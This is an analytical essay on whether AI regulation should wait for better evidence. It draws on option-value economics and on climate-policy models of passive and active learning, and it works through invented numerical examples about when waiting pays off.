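# Active and Passive Learning about AI Risk, and the Case for Delaying Regulation

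## Why waiting for evidence depends on where the evidence comes from

In economics, passive learning about an uncertain risk means taking whatever evidence turns up, while active learning means doing something to obtain evidence, such as paying for research or running a trial. The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments are deciding whether to regulate it now or wait until they understand its dangers better, and waiting makes sense only if their understanding improves in the meantime.

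The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the science, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly (passage reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2026). Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

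### The case for waiting to regulate

Thierer (2025) presented the case for waiting to the US House of Representatives in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He works at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, and he asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium", a time-limited ban on certain new AI rules at federal, state and local level. The ban was meant to give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and policymakers time to find out which problems need a rule. Courts and agencies would go on applying existing law to AI. His worry about haste had some basis, since legislators across the United States had introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, and many state bills defined "artificial intelligence" differently.

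Later that year the federal government nearly halted state AI laws, partly to give Congress time to design a national framework, but the plan failed (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *AI Regulation and Federalism*, 2025). More than 140 organisations opposed it in an open letter, which warned that AI companies would be free to cause harm without consequences (Tech Policy Press, *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*).

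A more formal version of the argument borrows from finance. Pindyck (1990) observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most business investment is largely irreversible, and a firm can usually delay it until it knows more about prices and costs. Such a firm holds a "real option", a right to invest without an obligation to do so. Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting* that regulators hold one too, and that the full value of a new rule includes both its immediate net benefits and the flexibility the regulator keeps or gives up by adopting it.

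The strongest argument for waiting is that a rule costs money to write, enforce and comply with, and most of that money is not recovered if the rule is repealed. Firms build products around the rule, and some firms never start. Early rule-makers are also likely to address the wrong problem, because nobody has yet seen which problems matter. Existing law would still apply in the meantime. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on AI, in addition to consumer protection and product recall powers. If the government can still adopt the rule next year, and everyone will know more by then, acting now provides one extra year of protection but results in a worse rule.

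Waiting for evidence works only if knowledge improves in the meantime and the government can still act afterward.

### Option value and irreversibility

The economics behind the argument began with the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, independently studied decisions that destroy something irreplaceable. Besides the obvious losses, such a decision rules out choices that might have looked better in light of new information. Bretteville and Aaheim (2003), in *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy*, describe the same effect as an extra value attached to alternatives that a decision maker can still reverse. This is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Environmental economists often call it "quasi-option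 value" because "option value" already referred to an older idea about risk-averse consumers. A choice is irreversible if it cannot be undone, or can be undone only at high cost, after new evidence arrives.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains why waiting can help, using the example of a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farmland. Nobody yet knows how valuable the living forest is, but the owner can find out by waiting one period. If the value is high, keeping the forest yields 320 and clearing it yields 140. If the value is low, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it yields 140. An owner who waits can choose the better action in either case, while one who commits at the start cannot switch and will sometimes have chosen wrongly. Waiting has this advantage only when uncertainty, irreversibility and learning are all present. Where the ignorance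 cannot be resolved, the OECD adds, "there is nothing to be gained by delay".

This is hard to apply to AI because regulation and deployment can both be irreversible. Firms cannot recover what they spend on compliance, and an agency with staff and a budget rarely abolishes itself. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies, and injuries cannot be undone. Climate economists faced the same problem. Bretteville and Aaheim describe one option value that favors early action, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere, and another that favors waiting, because money spent on cleaner equipment is sunk. Which should prevail depends on their relative size and on the cost of correcting a wrong first choice.

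How hard a rule is to reverse depends partly on how it is written. Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, treat AI regulation as an investment with built-in options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. A law with an expiry date, or one that an agency can amend quickly, preserves more option value than a permanent statute.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a rule costs 40, whether a government imposes it now or one period later, and prevents all harm from then on. AI is dangerous with probability 0.5. If it is dangerous and unregulated, it does harm of 20 in period one and 100 in period two. Regulating now costs 40 for certain, while never regulating leads to an expected harm of 60 (half of 120).

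A government that waits suffers expected harm of 10 in period one. Conclusive evidence then arrives with probability q. If it does, the government imposes the rule only if AI is dangerous, at an expected cost of 20. If no evidence arrives, the government still faces even odds of a harm of 100, an expected loss of 50, so it pays 40 for the rule anyway. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

10 + 20q + 40(1 − q) = 50 − 20q.

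Waiting costs less than regulating now, which costs 40, only when q exceeds 0.5. If the evidence is certain to arrive, waiting costs 30, a saving of 10. If q is 0.3, waiting costs 44, and the government would do better to regulate now. The danger and the cost of the rule are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from q.

Now let the rule become impossible to impose later, with probability r. Voters and businesses may have come to depend on the technology, its makers may have gained political weight, or copies of the system may have spread beyond anyone's control. Take the most favourable case for waiting, q = 1. A government that learns that AI is dangerous pays 40 if it can still act and suffers 100 if it cannot, so waiting costs

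10 + 0.5 × [40(1 − r) + 100r] = 30 + 30r.

Once r, the chance of losing the power to act, exceeds one third, waiting is no longer worthwhile even though perfect evidence is on its way. With both kinds of doubt, waiting is worthwhile only if q > (1 + r) / (2(1 − r)). A one-in-ten chance of losing the power to act raises the required q from 0.5 to about 0.61, and a one-in-five chance raises it to 0.75.

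The example so far counts heavily against early rules because the 40 cannot be recovered even if AI proves safe. If repeal instead recovers half of it, and r is again 0, the government has a 0.5q probability of learning that AI is safe and getting 20 back, so regulating now costs 40 − 10q. Waiting costs 50 − 20q, which is never less and is equal only when evidence is certain to arrive (q = 1). This assumes that evidence is as likely to arrive with the rule in force as without it, which may well be false.

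### What sets the chance of evidence

In the example q is a fixed number, and people who argue for waiting often treat it that way, as though knowledge will arrive whatever anyone does. In practice q depends on what produces the evidence, and governments influence some sources far more than others.

| Source of evidence | What produces it | If the government makes no rules | If the government bans use |
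|---|---|---|---|
| Time and others' research | Work that goes on whatever this government decides | Evidence arrives anyway | Evidence arrives anyway |
| Paid research | Money for tests and studies that need no public release | Evidence arrives if the government pays | Evidence arrives if the government pays |
| Deployment | People using the technology | Evidence grows with use, if somebody records it | Evidence stops |
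| Regulatory experiment | A rule, exemption or pilot with a planned way to measure its results | No experiment takes place | An experiment needs an exemption |

The case for waiting is strongest when evidence comes from the passage of time or from others' research, because the government gets the knowledge without having to produce it. Economists call this exogenous learning. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (van Wijnbergen and Willems, 2014) points out that much of the literature that followed Arrow and Fisher (and, separately, Henry) simply assumed it. Even when learning is exogenous, more research does not always reduce uncertainty. Bretteville and Aaheim note that better science widened the projected range of global warming between the UN climate panel's 1995 and 2001 reports.

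Funded research gives a weaker reason to wait. A government can fund laboratory studies of AI before or after it regulates, so the benefit comes from the funding rather than the delay.

Deployment is a separate source of evidence because laboratory tests miss some problems. The CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists, among that report's findings, that tests before release do not always predict how systems behave in the real world. It also notes that developers often control key information, so harm can occur publicly without the regulator learning much about its cause.

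American spaceflight is a good test of how much a waiting period teaches, and Thierer himself cites it as a precedent. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing rules for the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, except in response to serious accidents or near misses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), Congress meant this "learning period" to last eight years but has extended it several times, most recently to January 2028. The evidence depended on flights, though, and flights were rare. By May 2025 companies had flown only 51 licensed or permitted missions, at most 25 of them in the 17 years before 2021. In a review that Congress had required, the RAND Corporation also found that companies may be reluctant to share accident data for fear of helping competitors.

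In 2023 the FAA thought it was ready to start developing rules, while the main industry groups wanted to wait until companies had built up shared safety knowledge. RAND favored ending the wait, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. The FAA also expected to need about five years to get from its first advisory committee to a final rule. A decision to wait should account for that kind of lag, because harm continues after the evidence arrives and until a rule does. Waiting did little harm in one respect, since few people flew and no paying passenger had died as of May 2025. AI has far more users, so both evidence and harm can build up much faster.

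A strict rule can also stop evidence from arising, because nobody learns from use when use is banned. If no harm follows, observers cannot tell whether the technology was safe or the ban prevented the harm. In the worked example, the chance to recover half the rule's cost on repeal is then worthless, because the government never learns that it should repeal. Regulating early again costs the full 40, and waiting is again better when q is above 0.5. This loss of evidence is the best argument against a ban, but it is much weaker against a rule that lets use continue and requires firms to report what goes wrong.

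In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) base a strategy on that difference. They agree that governments should avoid overregulation for now, but want them to build institutions, information channels and legal powers quickly, because these take years to create. In the terms of the example, they want to raise q and lower r during the wait. Bullock (2026) gives top priority to whistleblower protection, reporting requirements and transparency mandates, and holds that these do not significantly hinder innovation. Thierer, who complains of "preemptive paperwork mandates" in state bills on algorithmic discrimination, would presumably expect them to hinder it more. Rinehart's position is less settled than it looks, because he writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, and detection needs somebody with the means and the right to look.

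### Two words with several meanings

The literature on learning uses "passive" and "active" inconsistently, which makes it easy to misread results when moving between papers. In *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, Hwang, Tol and Hofkes call learning passive when it is a by-product of decisions about a carbon tax, as the policymaker observes how the temperature responds to changes in emissions. They use "active learning" for investment in better climate observation and "experimentation" for a policy change made to gain information. Van Wijnbergen and Willems use "active learning" for that kind of experiment, in which governments cut emissions partly to see whether warming slows.

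Distinguishing active from passive learning by the policymaker's purpose is more useful for regulation. From here on, passive learning means learning that the policymaker takes no action to obtain, whether it comes with time or as a by-product of other choices. Active learning comes from an action that the policymaker chooses at least partly for the information. Paid research and regulatory experiments are active. Learning from deployment is usually passive, but it becomes active if a regulator permits a limited release to observe the results. Passive learning can still depend heavily on policy, since a ban on use ends learning from deployment.

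The word "delay" causes worse confusion, because it can mean waiting to deploy a technology or waiting to regulate it. Gans (2024), describing Acemoglu and Lensman's model of a risky new technology, uses it to mean "delaying AI adoption" until uncertainty about harm clears up. A moratorium on AI laws instead delays regulation while development and deployment continue. In the forest example, waiting to deploy leaves the trees standing, whereas waiting to regulate lets the owner keep felling them while officials study the value of the wood. Anyone who cites a finding that delaying adoption is worthwhile in support of a moratorium on rules therefore reverses its meaning.

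Rinehart does not make that mistake, because he treats the rule itself as the irreversible investment. But his conclusion depends on the rule being harder to undo than the deployment it would govern, which varies with the rule and the system. Waiting to deploy and waiting to regulate also affect q differently. A country that waits to deploy can learn only from laboratories and from what happens abroad, while one that waits to regulate keeps learning from its own deployment, with evidence that comes from harm to its public.

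## Climate models in which knowledge arrives unasked

Climate economists work out how the prospect of better evidence should change policy today by comparing two imaginary planners. Both limit greenhouse gas emissions now and can revise the limit later, and both have the same uncertain beliefs about how much harm warming will do. Only one of them will learn the truth before the later decision, so any difference between their limits today comes from the expectation of learning. In the simplest models this learning is exogenous, meaning that it happens regardless of what the planner does.

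A planner who expects to learn more about climate change has a reason to cut emissions more now, because greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, and a reason to cut them less, because spending on clean equipment cannot be recovered. Kolstad (1996), in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, compared the two effects in a model of the climate and the economy. The equipment mattered more, because a planner who learns that warming is mild cannot quickly run down what she has already bought. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, explains that the inability to take carbon back out of the air constrains a planner only if she might later want emissions below zero, and damage in Kolstad's model was not severe enough for that. Kolstad's results suggested that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it preserves flexibility.

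*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) disputed the common view that irreversible warming makes expected learning a reason to cut emissions more now. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein had derived two conditions that determine which way learning shifts a decision, and the Ulphs showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither. In their numerical model, a planner who expects to learn usually cuts less today than one who does not. Times Higher Education reported that, according to the research, cutting emissions would be economically damaging. That goes well beyond the model's result, because a planner who expects to learn may still cut a good deal.

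### Attitudes to risk

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) showed in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that the direction of the effect also depends on how people feel about risk. They compared two economies in which people decide how much to consume now of a good that may turn out to be toxic, with harm that depends on accumulated exposure. The economies are identical except that only one expects scientific findings before the next decision.

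The findings let people consume more if the good proves safe and less if it does not. This makes the future look better on average, so people worry less about it and consume more today (a wealth effect). But future exposure then depends on the findings, which makes the future look more uncertain, so cautious people consume less today (a precautionary effect).

Which effect is larger depends on two properties of the utility function v, which translates consumption into wellbeing. Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures dislike of risk. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly future risk motivates a person to save. Expected learning reduces consumption today only if P is greater than 2A. In the standard case where relative risk aversion is a constant γ, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c at consumption c, so the condition becomes γ < 1.

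In a numerical example, Gollier and colleagues gave high and low damage equal odds and assumed that future findings would shift them to 70:30 one way or the other. With γ at 0.5, the prospect of the findings cut today's consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if nobody can clean up the accumulated stock later. With γ at 2 and later cleanup possible, it raised consumption. With γ at exactly 1, the value many climate models use, it changed nothing. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why those models so often find that learning hardly matters. Estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so preferences alone give little guidance on whether the prospect of evidence should tighten or loosen policy.

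### When later evidence changes today's choice

Webster asked when expected learning matters at all. His argument works backwards from the second decision.

1. In period two the planner picks the emissions level with the lowest cost, counting both the cost of cutting and the damage. If she has learned the truth she fits the level to it, and otherwise she fits it to her average belief.
2. That level depends on period-one emissions only if they changed the cost of one more unit in period two, which economists call the marginal cost.
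3. If they did not, the best period-two choice is the same whatever she did before. Today's emissions may still cause damage later, but she expects the same amount of it whether or not she will learn.
4. She therefore sets today's emissions at the same level in both cases.

Learning has no effect on first-period emissions, x₁, when ∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0, where C₂ is the second-period cost and x₂ is second-period emissions. Webster published this result in 2002. An interaction between the periods is therefore necessary for learning to affect x₁, but it is not sufficient, because opposing effects can cancel out.

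In an invented example, without limits, emissions are 10 in each period. Cutting y units costs y²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last.

| Link between the periods | Emissions today if the planner will not learn | Emissions today if she will learn |
|---|---|---|
| None: every unit does harm of either 0 or 6, with equal odds | 7 | 7 |
| Harm accumulates: it is either zero or half the square of total emissions, with equal odds | 5 | 6 |
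| Emissions cannot fall: harm as in the first row, but period-two emissions cannot be lower than period-one emissions | 7 | 6 |

In the first row the planner expects harm of 3 per unit and cuts 3 units today. If she learns, she will later emit 10 or 4, but this doesn't affect what she should do now. Where harm accumulates, a planner who will learn can cut emissions to 2 later if the danger is real, so she can emit more today. Where emissions cannot fall, she may later want to drop to 4 and be unable to, so she emits less today.

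Webster describes the outcome as a balance of regrets. A planner may regret spending too much on emissions cuts if damage turns out low, or cutting too little if it turns out high. When she expects mild damage but sees a small chance of severe damage, the second regret outweighs the first, and learning tightens today's policy. When she expects severe damage but sees a small chance of mild damage, learning loosens it.

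He then tested the idea in a climate and economy model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with a first decision for 2010 to 2019 and a second for the rest of the century. Three quantities were uncertain: how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, how fast the ocean absorbs heat and carbon, and how costly warming is. The best first-period policy was to impose no limits, with or without learning, even though there was a 94% chance that the planner would choose a different path after learning the true values. Learning changed the first decision only under assumptions far more pessimistic than the experts' estimates.

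Learning made little difference in Webster's model at first because the periods barely interacted. It began to matter when he let early limits on emissions make later cuts cheaper by encouraging new technology. Learning then made the best limits stricter when expected damage was moderate and looser when it was high. He concluded that existing models were inadequate for judging the effect of learning, and that people who argue over whether to act now or wait to learn mostly disagree about the expected damage and the cost of preventing it.

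The invented AI rule in the previous section met Webster's condition because its cost was a single payment of 40, so paying in period one removed the cost in period two. Real AI rules probably involve some interactions between periods that favor early action and others that favor delay. Firms and users who build their work around an unregulated system make a later restriction more expensive. Officials who run a modest reporting rule may acquire skills and records that make a stricter rule cheaper, much as Webster's early limits did. Both effects would strengthen the case for some early action, while unrecoverable compliance spending weakens it. Someone who wants to wait for evidence therefore needs to show that acting now would make later decisions worse or more expensive.

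### Learning by watching the temperature

In other climate models the evidence comes from the warming itself. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, describe a planner who knows how much greenhouse gas is in the air and reads the global temperature every year. Temperature follows the rule

Tₜ = β Tₜ₋₁ + 0.97 log₂(Mₜ/M₀) + weather.

T is the warming since preindustrial times, M is the amount of greenhouse gas and M₀ is its preindustrial level. The unknown β is the share of last year's warming that persists. The climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases, is 0.97/(1 − β). The planner's prior estimate of β is 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The 0.65 estimate implies a climate sensitivity of 2.76°C.

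Each year she subtracts the known effect of the gases from the temperature, which leaves β times last year's warming plus random weather with a standard deviation of 0.11°C. She divides this by last year's warming to get a noisy estimate of β. The estimate is more precise in a warmer world because the same random weather is divided by a larger number. Bayes' rule combines the estimate with her prior, giving more weight to whichever is more precise, and the resulting posterior becomes her prior for the next year. At the model's starting point, with warming of 0.73°C, one estimate has an error of about 0.15 and reduces her uncertainty from 0.13 to about 0.10. Had warming been 1.5°C, the error would have been about 0.07, and her uncertainty would have fallen to about 0.06.

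In some climate models, learning is a by-product of emissions. Kelly and Tan report that Kelly and Kolstad (1999) proved, in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, that stricter climate policy slows learning. In Kelly and Tan's own simulations, the loss was small. After five years, the planner gave a 1.4% probability to a climate sensitivity above 4.26°C under a stricter policy and 1.3% under a looser one.

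The absence of visible harm is also weak evidence while warming is slight. Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, find that the carbon price should grow faster than the economy while past warming is too small to reveal its true long-run cost. The price's growth should slow only once warming is large enough to be informative. Similarly, years without a disaster from weak AI systems are little evidence that much stronger ones are safe.

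### How long it takes

Estimates of the time needed to learn vary widely. Kelly and Kolstad found that a planner who did not know the heat capacity of the ocean would need about 90 years. Leach (2007), in *The Climate Change Learning Curve*, treated both the persistence of temperature shocks and the effect of carbon on temperature as uncertain, and found that learning might take thousands of years. With both unknown, a run of warm years could be the result of emissions or the lingering effect of a chance shock, and the planner needs many more observations to tell which.

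Kelly and Tan also found that full learning is slow. A planner in their model needs about 80 years on average to establish the climate sensitivity to within 5%, at 95% confidence. But they asked as well how long she would need to rule out the worst cases, which they define as a sensitivity at least 1.5°C above her current estimate. Averaged over her initial beliefs, this takes about 17 years at the 99.9% confidence level. (Their detailed results give 14.6 years, or 24.4 if the model includes a separate ocean layer.)

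Ruling out extreme climate sensitivities is quicker than estimating the sensitivity closely because it requires less precision. If β is really 0.65, the planner can dismiss a sensitivity of 4.26°C once she is confident that β is below about 0.77. To estimate the sensitivity to within 5%, she has to tell 0.65 from about 0.67. That gap is roughly one seventh as wide, and narrower gaps take many more years of noisy data to resolve. Kelly and Tan's planner also gave the extreme cases a probability of only about 16.5% to begin with, which had to fall to 0.1%.

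The advantage shrinks when climate sensitivity is high, because small differences in β then imply large differences in eventual warming. If the true sensitivity is 5°C, the planner must distinguish a β of about 0.81 from one of 0.85 to rule out a higher sensitivity, which takes about 16 years instead of seven. For still higher sensitivities it takes 90 years or more. The average of 17 years is short partly because the planner initially thought such high sensitivities unlikely. A government that expects quick reassurance about AI also assumes that severe danger is unlikely, and it would wait longest in the cases where waiting does the most harm.

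Kelly and Tan's planner is also uncertain about only one quantity, the climate sensitivity. The two acknowledge that learning would be slower with several unknowns at once, and that their model has no tipping points, thresholds beyond which damage jumps or becomes irreversible. *Calibrating Informational Dynamics*, presented at a 2018 session of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists, argued that convenient statistical assumptions had made learning in such models artificially fast, and that real learning would be several times slower. The record up to then supported this. In Kelly and Tan's central simulation, the planner's 95% range for the sensitivity shrinks from 0.97–7.09°C in 2005 to 2.39–3.30°C in 2015. Scientists' actual estimates, the paper noted, had not narrowed for decades.

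### How much expected learning should change policy

Faster learning matters in Kelly and Tan's model because the worst cases drive the planner's early caution. If she will never learn the climate sensitivity, she initially emits 38% less than she would if she knew it was 2.76°C, as a kind of insurance. If she expects to learn, she emits 19% less. The prospect of evidence therefore removes about half of the extra cut, but she still cuts emissions more at the start than her best guess alone would justify. For a planner who cares more about the future, the two figures rise to 47% and 36%, and learning removes only about a quarter of the extra cut.

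Karp and Zhang (2001), in *Bayesian Learning and the Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, found a much smaller effect. Their regulator learns from observed damage instead of temperature. They compared three regulators: one who does not learn, one who takes future observations as given, and one who recognises that his own emissions limits affect what he will observe. The best level of emissions was nearly the same for all three, though it depended strongly on the regulator's current beliefs. They concluded that hope for improved science "may be a red herring" in debates about current policy.

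They caution that this result comes from one set of parameters in one model. That model is also a poor test of whether emissions help a regulator learn, because its random shocks multiply the damage. More carbon increases the signal and the noise in proportion, so the regulator's uncertainty shrinks at the same rate whatever he emits. In Kelly and Tan's model, by contrast, warming makes each observation more informative. Their planner also faces a substantial chance of extreme outcomes, which probably explains most of the difference in how much learning matters between the two models.

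In *Learning and climate change*, O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues (2006) reviewed the latest work and reported "a clear consensus" that the prospect of learning does not support postponing emissions reductions. Kolstad, Alistair Ulph, Treich and Webster were among the 17 coauthors, though their own models had shown that learning can justify somewhat smaller cuts today. These positions are compatible, because making smaller cuts now is different from postponing them. However, the consensus concerned a problem in which a government can choose any level of emissions, so it applies more easily to AI rules that a government can introduce by degrees than to an all-or-nothing ban.

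### When evidence misleads

All these planners become better informed with time, but O'Neill and colleagues also noted research on how learning can lead people astray. Climate scientists use the term "negative learning" for cases where new technical information moves beliefs away from what later proves right. Negative learning may have affected policy on the ozone layer, estimates of the stability of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and forecasts of population and energy use.

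A planner who uses Bayes' rule can still become more certain of a wrong answer if her model is wrong. In Kelly and Tan's equations, the planner's uncertainty falls every year by an amount that depends on how warm the world is, not on whether the temperature surprised her. It therefore keeps falling even if the model omits an important process. Simulations of climate policy with this kind of error have produced bad decisions and large losses.

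Even sound evidence can affect people differently. The UN climate panel narrowed its "likely" range for climate sensitivity between its fifth and sixth assessment reports. Freeman, Groom and colleagues, in *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness to act*, calculate that a policymaker who took each report at face value would have become less willing to act, because the range was narrower. One who used Bayes' rule to combine the new report with earlier doubts might have become more willing.

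The previous section's worked example shows how misleading evidence could reduce the benefit of waiting. Suppose evidence about AI is certain to arrive after one period, while the government can still act, but if AI is dangerous, there is a probability w that the evidence wrongly shows it to be safe. The government then makes no rule and suffers the full harm, just as if it had lost the power to act. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 30 + 30w, and waiting has no benefit when w is one-third.

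## Climate models in which policy or research produces knowledge

A climate planner can produce evidence by changing emissions partly to see how the temperature responds, or by paying for instruments that measure it more precisely. Her chance of getting evidence then depends on what she does, and a rule can raise that chance as well as lower it.

### A cut in emissions as an experiment

Many opponents of emissions cuts say that governments should wait until they know whether people are causing the warming. Van Wijnbergen and Willems ask what someone who is sincerely unsure about this should want. In their model, the temperature changes from one period to the next by

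Δτₜ = α + βcₜ + εₜ.

Here c is emissions, α is warming that happens whatever people emit (from a change in the sun, for example), and ε is random weather, which stays within known limits. The sceptic considers two hypotheses, that warming is man-made (α = 0 and β > 0) and that it is natural (α > 0 and β = 0).

When emissions c equal α/β, both hypotheses predict the same warming, so a planner who keeps emissions at that level learns nothing. The further emissions are from that level, the more the predictions differ. If E is the largest possible weather disturbance, the chance of learning the truth in one period is |α − βc|/2E, up to 1. The table uses values from one of the paper's examples (α = 2, β = 7, E = 0.6), with emissions as a share of the remaining fossil fuel and warming in arbitrary units.

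| Emissions | Warming if man-made | Warming if natural | Chance of learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 to 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.29 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0 |
| 0.37 | 2.0 to 3.2 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.46 | 2.6 to 3.8 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 1 |

If emissions are 0.20 and warming turns out to be 1.0, the planner knows that the warming is man-made, because natural warming would be at least 1.4. Warming of 1.7 fits both hypotheses, so she learns nothing from it.

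Van Wijnbergen and Willems assume that the world is now at the uninformative level, since sceptics say they cannot tell the effect of current emissions from natural variation. Carbon dioxide has also risen steadily since the Second World War, without a sudden change that might show whether temperature follows it. A sharp cut in emissions would provide such a change. In an earlier version, van Wijnbergen and Willems explain that the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air need not fall, because a slower rise should already slow the warming. They expect the answer to take about 15 years, the time climate scientists need to tell a real change in the trend from weather. Kelly and Tan's planner needs 80 years to measure the climate's sensitivity closely, because it is harder to find out how much emissions matter than whether they matter at all.

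A sharp rise in emissions would be as informative as a cut, but nobody could take the gas back out of the air if it proved harmful. After a cut, people can still burn the fuel later if the gas proves harmless, so the sceptic should experiment by cutting emissions.

A sceptic may even want lower emissions than someone who is convinced that warming is man-made. Her doubt lowers the damage she expects, which is a reason to emit more, but unlike the believer she has something to learn, which is a reason to emit less. With the numbers in the table, a sceptic who gives the hypotheses even odds should emit about 0.12 in the first period, compared with 0.14 for the believer and 0.29 for a sceptic who ignores learning. The sceptic's best choice is not always below the believer's, but this is more likely when the suspected effect of emissions is large, the weather is less noisy and the sceptic already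 leans towards the man-made explanation.

The equations support cutting emissions over raising them less strongly than the verbal argument does. In the model, each unit of gas does the same harm however much is already in the air, so if warming is man-made, the planner's best choice in the second period does not depend on her choice in the first. The periods are linked only because fuel is finite. If she learns that warming is natural, she wants to burn all the remaining fuel, and more remains if she held back earlier. With the same numbers and even odds, raising emissions to 0.46 gives her about 85% of the gain from cutting them to 0.12. The model omits irreversible damage, such as the extinction of species, which would strengthen the case for a cut.

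Governments have run something like this experiment before. In the 1960s, Norwegians noticed more of their lakes and streams turning acidic but disagreed about whether pollution was the cause. Countries cut sulfur emissions sharply in the 1970s and 1980s anyway, the water became less acidic after some years, and sceptics changed their minds. In 2013 the European Union banned pesticides that some scientists had linked to the deaths of bees, a link that others disputed. It planned to keep the ban for two years unless new evidence arrived sooner.

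### Whether a limit on AI would teach as much

These cases qualify the earlier point that nobody learns from a ban. People could already see that the lakes were acid but disagreed about the cause, so a fall in acidity after the emissions cut was informative. Some AI harms may be similar. Suppose that reports of fraud with cloned voices are rising, and officials do not know whether AI tools are responsible or victims have become more willing to report it. A temporary limit on the tools would help officials find out if they had counted reports beforehand and predicted how far the number would fall if the tools were responsible. The answer might come in months instead of 15 years. But AI systems and the ways people use them also change within months, whereas α and β in the model stay fixed, so officials would need to compare the results with a place that had no limit.

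If no disaster follows a limit on AI, that does not show whether the limit prevented one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI, if not banned, has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a 50% chance that it has no chance of causing one. After ten years under a complete ban, the probability that AI is dangerous would still be 50%. After ten years with neither a ban nor a catastrophe, it would fall only to about 47.5%. Evidence about rare and extreme harms therefore has to come from something other than counting disasters.

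Reversibility carries over to AI only in part. A company can restore access to a system on its own servers within a day, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published, so a temporary limit before publication leaves it able to choose either option later. Fuel left in the ground can still be used later, but the benefits lost during a year of restricting AI, such as diagnoses that doctors would otherwise have missed, cannot be recovered. The finite-fuel argument therefore does not apply to AI, and the case for experimenting by restriction depends on how much irreversible harm unrestricted use could do.

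The restriction must also leave little wasted investment if it is lifted. Van Wijnbergen and Willems concede that emissions cuts may require equipment that is wasted if warming turns out to be natural. They favour Kolstad's temporary carbon tax partly because firms can respond by raising prices instead of buying equipment. A temporary cap on how many people can use an AI system is closer to such a tax than a rule that forces the developer to rebuild the system.

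The case for waiting is weaker if a restriction produces evidence. In the invented example of an AI rule that costs 40, with half recoverable on repeal, waiting costs 50 − 20q, where q is the chance that evidence arrives without a rule. Let s be the chance that it arrives with the rule in force. Regulating now costs 40 − 10s, which is less than the cost of waiting whenever q is below (1 + s)/2. If the rule is certain to produce the evidence (s = 1), waiting is never better.

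A single country may still hesitate to experiment, because it bears the whole cost while others share the knowledge. But its example might encourage others to experiment, and economic theory does not settle which effect is stronger.

### Paying for better observations

Hwang and colleagues doubt that policy experiments are very informative about problems that unfold over decades, although such experiments may work for faster ones such as monetary policy. In earlier models, the planner had one instrument, the carbon tax, which affected both emissions and what she could observe. In their model, she also chooses how much to spend on measuring the temperature, so she can learn faster without emitting more.

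Each year's temperature reading contains two kinds of noise. In the 2016 conference version of the paper, natural variation has a standard deviation of 0.08°C and measurement error one of 0.06°C, for a combined standard deviation of 0.10°C. Investment in observation reduces only the measurement error. The variance of that error is $3.42 million divided by the total invested in weather stations, ships and buoys, which Hwang and colleagues put at $950 million in 2005. This gives a variance of 0.0036, the square of 0.06, and doubling the investment would halve it. Natural variation accounts for the other 64% of the total variance.

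This limits how much faster the planner can learn. Across 1,000 simulated histories with a true climate sensitivity of 3°C, she took 45 years to halve her relative uncertainty about the sensitivity, compared with 51 years using existing instruments. The gain was larger for the worst cases. By 2105 she put the probability of a sensitivity above 4.5°C at 1.9%, compared with 5.0% under passive observation.

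Better information also lowers the best carbon tax, by an amount that depends on how quickly damage grows with warming. The table gives the tax for 2015 in dollars per ton of carbon.

| What the planner knows or learns | Standard damage | Damage that rises steeply at high temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the climate sensitivity | 32.0 | 37.7 |
| Is uncertain and never learns | 39.0 | 201.2 |
| Learns from existing observations | 37.6 | 56.4 |
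| Also pays for better observations | 35.8 | 43.2 |

With standard damage, better instruments reduce the carbon tax by about 5%. With steep damage they reduce it by 23%, but existing observations have already removed almost nine-tenths of the extra tax that uncertainty added. In both cases the planner taxes carbon from the start while also paying for research, and the tax stays above the level she would choose if she knew the climate sensitivity.

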